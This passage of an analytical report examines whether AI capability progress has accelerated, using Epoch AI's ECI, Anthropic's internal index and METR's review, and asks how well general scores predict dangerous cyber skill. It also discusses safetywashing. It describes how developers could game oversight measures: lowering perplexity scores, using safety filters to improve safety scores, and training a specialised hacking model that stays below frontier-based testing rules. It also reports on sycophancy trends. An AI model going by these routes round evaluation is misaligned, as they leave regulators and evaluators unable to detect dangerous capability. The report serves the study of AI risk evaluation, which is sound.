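$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of a model from the line, $t_i$ the release dates and $\bar t$ their average. In Epoch AI's data, $s$ is about 1.2 ECI points for recent frontier models. With four models released a month apart, the standard error is 6.4 points a year, nearly half of the recent pace of 14 points a year. After a full year of monthly releases it is 1.1. Searching for the best breakpoint makes matters worse, because the search favours dates after which a few models happened to do well.

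The real ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the test would not have flagged the 2024 acceleration. The evidence for that acceleration comes from a longer record and other measures.

### A bend or a jump

Epoch AI has since used data from September 2026 to fit separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. The line for 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

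These lines do not have to meet. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. Reasoning models therefore brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. A fit that forces the two lines to meet cannot include a jump, so it makes the slope steeper or the breakpoint earlier instead. This may be why Ho and colleagues' break came several months before the first reasoning model.

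In the short run, a jump can look more dramatic than a lasting change of pace. For example, capability that has been rising by 14 points a year might jump by 5 points and then continue at the old pace, or its pace might double. In either case, an analyst draws a line from the last point before the change to the newest model and compares its slope with the slope of the old trend.

| Time since the change | Slope ratio after a 5-point jump | Slope ratio after a doubling of pace |
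|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Only time separates the two cases. After a jump the ratio drifts back towards 1, whereas a change of pace keeps it up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions for the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best predicted the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several curves that bend upwards throughout also did well. Separate lines imply that the pace changed once and then held steady, while the upward-bending curves imply that it is still increasing, so we can't tell from these data how fast progress will be.

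A fourth measure, built from the machine-learning problems of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not specially trained their models for. But the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, too short a period to detect a change of pace reliably. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields without such checks.

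The public frontier shows no clear second bend so far. Epoch AI's reasoning line reaches about 166 in September 2026, matching the score the same method gave GPT-6 Astra that month. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November is at the top of the 164 to 174 range expected from the trend for the next record model. But that score comes from the newer Bayesian method, so it should not be plotted on the same line.

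### Anthropic's internal index

In April 2026 Anthropic included a slope ratio in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks, to check whether AI assistance was about to compress two years of progress into one. It adapted Epoch AI's method to build its own index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few scores link the two sources, so AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values.

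Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it, getting ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are nearly the same, so the later slopes account for almost all of the difference. The line after the Opus 4.6 break covers only about two months, so an error of 2 points in one model's score can change its slope by 12 points a year.

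The error on that score was large because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic estimated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method leaves out the uncertainty about what kinds of benchmark to include. Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have given the new model's strengths more or less weight.

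It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. This is a sensible precaution, given how much Canada's measure of common inflation changed when it was re-estimated.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its capability trend had steepened, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of its research.

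1. **Human researchers made the advances it could identify.** The people involved said in interviews that they had had no significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details are confidential.

2. **The slope looks backwards.** The models that could have helped to build Mythos Preview are its predecessors. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would only show in later models.

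3. **Faster work does not mean equally fast progress.** In a staff survey, the average estimate was that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But ideas also need computing power to test them at scale, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2.

4. **Early reports of AI discoveries shrank on inspection.** In some cases, what had looked like an independent discovery was a competent execution of a plan that a person had specified.

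The third reason depends heavily on the elasticity $\varepsilon$ in a model where overall progress grows with researchers' output $L$ as $L^{\varepsilon}$. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold. This implies an elasticity of $\ln 2/\ln 40 = 0.19$, so the observed fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only $4^{0.19} = 1.3$. With an elasticity of 0.4, the factor would be 1.7. The conclusion also relies on the survey, and staff can't easily judge how productive they would be without a tool they use every day.

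Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later in April, placed that model 1 point above the earlier trend. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. Because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, it did not extend the frontier, and its score could neither confirm nor refute the bend. It also came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show much about that model's effect on research.

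### METR's review

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the reasoning behind the report's conclusions.

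METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures from the AECI:

| Estimate of the pace since October 2025, relative to before | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
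| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The range of estimates across analysis choices extends much lower than the confidence interval. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the interval alone understates the uncertainty. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. With the internal models included, the ratio rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9, whereas a single jump should have made it fall.

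Epoch AI's public scores show how much a single model can change the estimated speedup. Between February 2024 and September 2025, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose from 126.5 to 146.9, or 12.9 points a year. By late May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 157.7, which puts the later pace at 16.4 points a year, 1.3 times the earlier pace. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which raised that ratio to 1.7.

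Anthropic's ratio may exceed the one for all developers partly because Anthropic was catching up. On the same scores, its best model was more than 3 points behind GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and held the record by June 2026. A company that catches up has to improve faster than the frontier, even if the frontier advances at a steady pace. METR considers two other explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

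METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. This need not contradict Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, which concerned earlier work with weaker models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Better ideas from human researchers remain a possible cause, and no capability index can separate their effect from AI's.

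If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The Mythos Preview card counts only acceleration due to AI, so by its standard the pace has not doubled. With METR's upper figure of 3, AI alone would have raised the pace to 2.6 times its old level. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

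Anthropic was also close to the threshold. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company called it plausible in the private version that it had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Given the width of METR's estimates, the index is not precise enough for a rule that depends on whether the ratio is 1.9 or 2.1.

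### How stretching the scale creates or removes a bend

All these ratios assume that a 10-point gain means the same amount of progress at 130 as at 160. Suppose an analyst replaces every capability $C$ with $h(C)$, where $h$ is any function that always increases. No model changes rank, but the pace becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,h(C(t)) = h'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

The new pace is the old pace multiplied by how much $h$ stretches the scale at that level. If $h$ stretches the upper part of the scale twice as much as the lower part, a steady trend will have a slope ratio of 2.

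Rescaling can also make an accelerating trend straight. On the ECI scale, Ho and colleagues' trend rises by about 8 points a year and then by about 16. If an analyst halves every distance above the score at the breakpoint, the trend becomes a straight line of about 8 points a year, and the models stay in the same order.

Time horizons, which double with about every 4.5 ECI points, are a less artificial example. The table shows a hypothetical model series that starts with a time horizon of one hour and gains 14 points a year.

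| | Start | After one year | After two years | Second year's gain divided by the first's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 136 | 150 | 164 | 1.0 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 8.6 hours | 75 hours | 8.6 |

The same models show steady progress in ECI points and enormous acceleration in hours.

The method can estimate how far apart models are in capability only because it assumes that every benchmark's score curve has the same S shape, differing only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. Claims about acceleration therefore depend on the assumed curve far more than claims about which model is better do.

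The mix of tests can have a similar effect. If recent benchmarks favour the long chains of reasoning that developers now train their models to produce, the index will show the newest models moving further ahead of older ones, even if the score curve is correct.

### Anchoring the scale to something outside it

One reply to this objection is to tie the scale to a quantity with its own units, such as the time horizon. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year overall, which corresponds to time horizons doubling every four to five months. An evaluator can then check, without using the capability scale, whether the doubling time has shortened.

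The doubling time seems to have shortened. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that it fell from seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the ECI in April of that year. The estimates all show progress speeding up, but they differ on how much and exactly when.

Training compute offers a second anchor. Among models that share the same training recipe, Ho and colleagues write capability as

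$$C = k\ln F + b$$

where $F$ is the amount of computation used in training, $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms, and $k$ is the gain from more compute. Three families of Llama models give an average $k$ of 0.168, so ten times the compute is worth $0.168 \times \ln 10 = 0.39$ units, or about 9 ECI points. An acceleration of the index from 8 to 16 points a year would then be like going from a 7.4-fold to a 54-fold increase in compute every year, with algorithms held fixed.

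Neither anchor is very firm. The estimates of $k$ range from 0.12 to 0.20, so a tenfold increase in compute could add about 7 to 11 points. These estimates come from older models of modest capability, and the relationship may differ at today's frontier. Measuring time horizons on a log scale is also a choice, since going from one minute to two may not be as large an advance as going from one month to two. METR's tasks come largely from software, one of the areas where developers have concentrated their training, so time horizons and the ECI could both have changed pace because of that training rather than broader progress.

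Anchors still make a claim of acceleration more useful because they make it testable. An evaluator could check whether time horizons now double every four months instead of every seven, whereas the claim that "capability is growing twice as fast" doesn't specify what has doubled.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. As a yardstick, they suggested an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, or word fragments, it is

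$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

Measuring perplexity doesn't require an S-shaped curve or a collection of benchmarks, although somebody still has to choose the text. It doesn't solve the scale problem, though, because a fall in perplexity from 8 to 7 may bring a much smaller or larger gain in useful abilities than a fall from 4 to 3.

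Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models reasoned better but predicted text worse, which fits the first objection. Their finding also suggests that a developer could game a perplexity limit by using further training to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without making it less able. Reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks rather than accurate prediction, so a company close to the limit could use it to keep improving its models. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning among the changes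 that coincided with the acceleration of 2024, so a perplexity limit might have done little to slow that acceleration.

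## Predicting dangerous capabilities from the general trend

A general capability score is often available soon after a model's release, before anyone has tested the model thoroughly for a specific danger such as skill at cyberattacks. If that skill closely followed general capability, developers and governments could use the general trend to predict roughly when dangerous models will arrive. The prediction is a straight line plus an error:

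$$y_m = a + bC_m + r_m$$

Here $y_m$ is the skill of model $m$ in the dangerous field and $C_m$ is its general capability. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from earlier models, and $r_m$ is the residual, the part of the skill that general capability doesn't predict.

Suppose cyber skill is on the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and that a skill of 170 is dangerous. If the best model has a general score of 162, the trend of 14 points a year will reach 170 in about seven months. But a model with a general score of 162 and a cyber residual of +8 already has a cyber skill of 170. An attacker can use all of that extra skill, even though it counts as noise in a general index.

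Residuals of this size are compatible with a strong correlation. If cyber skill has a standard deviation of 10 points across models and correlates with general capability at 0.9, the residuals have a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 4.4$ points. With normally distributed residuals, a model whose general score is 7 points below the threshold still has a 5% chance of exceeding it in cyber skill. Evaluators who find that risk too high would have to start testing directly about six months before the trend reaches the threshold. At 8 points below the threshold, one model has about a 3% chance of exceeding it, but among twenty such models with independent residuals, the chance that at least one does is about half.

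Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *ExploitGym*. They gave AI agents 898 known software flaws, with two hours for each, and asked them to turn each one into an exploit, an attack that runs unauthorised code. They switched off the AI developers' safety filters and the software's standard defences. The general scores in the table are from Epoch AI.

| Model | General ECI | Working exploits |
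|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 4 |

The general score ranks these six models fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But GPT-5.4 produced almost eight times as many exploits as Opus 4.7, which is only about half a point behind it on the general scale. Part of that gap is due to persistence, since Opus 4.7 often classified flaws as unexploitable early on and spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 104 for GPT-5.4. Different instructions might make Opus 4.7 work for longer, so its low count is weak evidence that it can't produce more exploits.

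### Forecasting harder tasks from easier ones

The best evidence that general scores can predict other abilities comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming, and used them to predict scores on tasks outside the battery:

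$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \alpha + \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3$$

Here $y$ is the score on the new task and $S_1$ to $S_3$ are the model's positions on the three components.

To test the method, they fitted the equation to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because large models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. For arithmetic tasks, they removed the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the battery and lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original level, since the prediction would otherwise have been too easy. They also published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. In both tests, the predictions matched the actual scores well and were much better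 than predictions from training compute.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only data from weaker models. This is closer to predicting cyberattack skill, but the test set included only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other.

The method cannot forecast performance on a dangerous task that every model so far has failed completely, because it estimates the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from weaker models' scores on that task. Once weaker models have begun to succeed, general ability can predict how quickly success will grow.

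Later work supports part of the result. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used only the first component and left the target benchmark out when calculating it. Across 38 models, the component predicted later models' scores with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

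Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for cyber skill was too slow, however. They predicted scores on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, using release dates and users' ratings of chatbots because many frontier models lacked benchmark scores. With the best available agent software, they expected a score of 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December 2026 (95% interval starting in April 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, but Opus 4.6 would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the new reasoning models could make their forecasts too conservative. The error may therefore come from the general trend, which sped up, rather than from the link between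 general ability and hacking.

Other researchers have tried to predict task scores from pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that a simple linear relationship fit closely in only 39% of cases. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores on some tasks level off or fall as models grow. These results are only indirect evidence against the approach of Ruan and colleagues, who used benchmark scores as predictors, but they are a reason to check each dangerous ability separately.

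### An index of cyber skill

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures hacking ability directly. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of this ability, and sceptics thought the company was exaggerating it. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits, into a cyber version of the ECI.

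For a domain index, Epoch AI normally takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, holds them fixed, and re-estimates every model's capability using only that domain's benchmarks. This doesn't work for cybersecurity, because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. The current version of the cyber index first adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general data and fits everything together, so that models tested on both kinds of benchmark link the two. It then follows the usual method, holding the benchmark parameters fixed and re-estimating capabilities from the cyber scores alone.

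The index still required some judgement. For instance, ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited to run code, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This raises Mythos Preview's score for its 157 exploits from 17% to 27%. Epoch AI reports that setting this cap anywhere at or above 50% barely changes its results.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some early comparisons found the two models about equal because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score.

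Harder benchmarks showed the difference. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any under the same conditions. A forecaster using Ruan and colleagues' method would have had only the other models' scores of zero to fit.

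A model can be ahead of schedule in general capability too, so its lead over the trend in time isn't the same as a residual. Anthropic's general index put Mythos Preview above the company's earlier trend, though with large error bars, so part of its cyber lead may reflect a jump in general capability. That index uses a different scale and set of models, so it can't give the size of the residual. GPT-5.5's general score doesn't explain its lead, because the score was about a point below Epoch AI's general trend line for the model's release date.

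### Why skill at finding flaws is less certain

Attackers have to find an unknown flaw before they can exploit it. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it looked at public records of newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies.

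The number of flaws found depends on effort as well as skill. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

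A newer benchmark, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), tests whether models can find and patch security bugs. In November 2026 its nine leading models all scored between 75% and 80%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, scored slightly higher than the larger Claude Opus 5.5. General capability evidently explains little of the difference in scores among the leading models on this test, though differences this small could also be chance.

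### Domain strengths and specialised models

Indices for mathematics and software use benchmarks that are already in the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher in software than on the general index and lower in mathematics, though the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. These differences, or residuals, can therefore persist across a developer's models, and a forecaster could include past residuals in the prediction.

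These indices can't show whether one field is advancing faster than the others in the long run, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If every developer began training heavily for hacking, cyber skill could rise quickly while each model's residual stayed near zero. A danger threshold therefore needs an absolute definition, such as the ability to take over a particular kind of network.

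Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, scores 95.6, while Llama 2-7B, a general model with about a fifth as many parameters, scores 98.4. The intervals around both scores are wide, so their order is uncertain, but DeepSeek Coder's skill at programming clearly did not result in a high score.

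If a company took a model with a general score of 140 and trained it intensively for hacking, its general score would stay near 140 as long as the training improved nothing else, because the index has almost no cyber benchmarks. In June 2026, that score was 22 points behind the frontier, or more than a year and a half at the recent pace. A rule that required danger tests only for models near the frontier would not cover it. The chance of such a model appearing depends partly on whether abilities rest on one underlying capacity or improve separately, which the scores so far have not settled.

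### Refusals and weak elicitation

A low score on a dangerous task can also mean that the model refused, or that the evaluators didn't get the best out of it. If a model refuses a fraction $q$ of the tasks and succeeds at a fraction $p$ of the rest, its measured score is

$$y = (1-q)\,p$$

A model that could solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks but refuses half of them scores 30%. If the benchmark's slope is 0.1, the refusals lower the model's estimated capability by 12.5 points, or almost eleven months of progress at the recent pace, although its skill is unchanged.

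The effect can be much larger. GPT-5.5 produced 120 exploits in ExploitGym without OpenAI's default filters and none with them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that developers can use such filters to improve a safety score without reducing the underlying capability.

Refusals can also reverse the order of models. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten models on requests that ranged from explaining a flaw to building an exploit for it. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seldom refused and had the highest success rates on risky requests, at 59–64%. Yet in general capability the best open-weight models had recently lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. (The trend of 14 points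 a year would make 8 points worth seven months, so conversions between points and time are rough.)

Whether to count refusals as failures depends on how the score will be used. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that counting them as zero describes the model as deployed, while leaving them out describes what it does when it complies. The first score is useful for judging a public product with its safeguards in place, but the second matters more if somebody might bypass those safeguards or steal the model.

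Weak elicitation means testing a model with poor instructions, tools or time limits, so it performs below its ability. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified with simple agent software, while the best public system built on the same model scored 62%. They forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026 based on the best public results, but in January 2028 based on their own simple set-up.

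Time limits can hold back strong models more than weak ones. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 found nearly all its exploits within 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still finding more near the six-hour mark. The standard two-hour limit therefore understated Mythos Preview's lead.

Refusals and weak elicitation only lower scores, so adding benchmarks with the same problem doesn't correct the error. Anthropic runs some of its tests for dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards. This avoids most refusals, but evaluators still have to find good tools and instructions, and they can't be sure that nobody will find better ones later.

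### Rare successes

Most benchmarks report an average, which can hide the results that matter most. In a simulated attack with ten steps, for example, only the last step might give control of the network. Suppose model A always completes six steps and then gets stuck, while model B completes four steps in 90% of attempts and all ten in the other 10%. A has the higher average, at 60% to B's 46%, but only B ever gains control of the network.

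Epoch AI encountered a real case of this with its cyber index. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The index uses the average number of steps, which the institute hadn't published for Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI had to leave this result out. Ten failures also don't show that the other models can't complete the attack, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row.

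An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time would look almost harmless in an average, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The higher figure is relevant only when failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed. In some real attacks, a failed first attempt alerts the defenders, so the average success rate is the better guide.

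Attackers can also combine models. Mythos Preview, the best single model in ExploitGym, solved 157 tasks in the standard two hours, but all the models together, including longer runs by two of them, solved 239. A total score also doesn't show which tasks a model solved. GPT-5.5 produced fewer exploits than Mythos Preview overall, but more that worked against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (22 compared with 12). Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially important sign of advanced skill.

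## Telling safe behaviour apart from general capability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, whereas safe behaviour is what it does when it could act otherwise, such as refusing to help with an attack or admitting a mistake. Developers report benchmark scores for safe behaviour, but many of these scores also depend on knowledge and reasoning. A developer may therefore be able to raise them just by training a larger model, so a higher score may not show progress on safety.

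### Correlating safety scores with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title term to describe presenting capability gains as safety progress. They proposed a simple test to identify benchmarks that make this possible.

1. **Measure general capability.** They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and applied PCA. The first component held 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text. A model's position on this component is its capability score.
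2. **Put the safety scores in one direction.** If a benchmark reports successful attacks, for example, they counted failed attacks instead, so that a higher score always means safer.
3. **Correlate the two.** They calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score across the models.

Among the chat models, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated highly with capability.

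| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
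| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

More capable chat models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may generally correlate more with capability than scores on tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it.

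The strongest correlation in the table is WMDP's, and it is negative. WMDP is a knowledge test that counts wrong answers as safe, so it measures capability almost as directly as ETHICS does. But it is hard to use for safetywashing, because training a larger model lowers the score. A benchmark's correlation with capability therefore shows whether general progress raises its score, not whether it measures something separate from capability.

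Sometimes a different scoring rule is enough to separate the two. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure of it is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $p$ of the time, the score is

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time but whose stated confidence is 80% has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time has a much worse score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Across chat models, good Brier scores on MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based only on the calibration error correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

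### What a high correlation does and doesn't imply

Safety improvements that come from greater capability are still real. A user who gets fewer false answers benefits whether the model became more honest or just learned more. Ren and colleagues mainly argue that safety researchers should prioritise problems that scale doesn't solve. They reason that if a benchmark captures a safety property well and the score rises with scale, the property will probably improve without safety researchers' help. They recommend that anyone introducing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than general progress would explain.

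This advice is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how well the benchmark measures the property. Scores on a test of easy cases may track capability closely while the rare, serious cases remain unsolved. A property can also improve with scale without improving enough. And a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since random numbers would have one too.

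The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. For CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, it was 0.29 among chat models and −0.32 among base models. For the ambiguous questions of BBQ, another bias test, it was −0.37 among chat models and 0.31 among base models. Some of this difference may be chance, since with 26 models a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.6. Even that range is too narrow, because eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and so are far from independent. The high correlations were more stable, and TruthfulQA's was 0.70 among base models.

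Changes in how developers train models can alter the correlation without any change to the benchmark. If they began removing weapons knowledge from their most capable models, WMDP's negative correlation would shrink and might become positive. Newer models also tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the measurement whenever training methods change.

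*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that differences between groups can account for most of a pooled correlation. It tested ten models in ten languages and found that higher MMLU accuracy correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after subtracting each model's and each language's average, so a model that did unusually well on MMLU in one language was no safer in that language.

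### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues studied older models, mostly using questions and chat prompts. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for agents, which act through software tools. They asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one safety score in place of another. They ran four benchmarks with the official code on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025.

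- **R-Judge** asks the model to label records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe.
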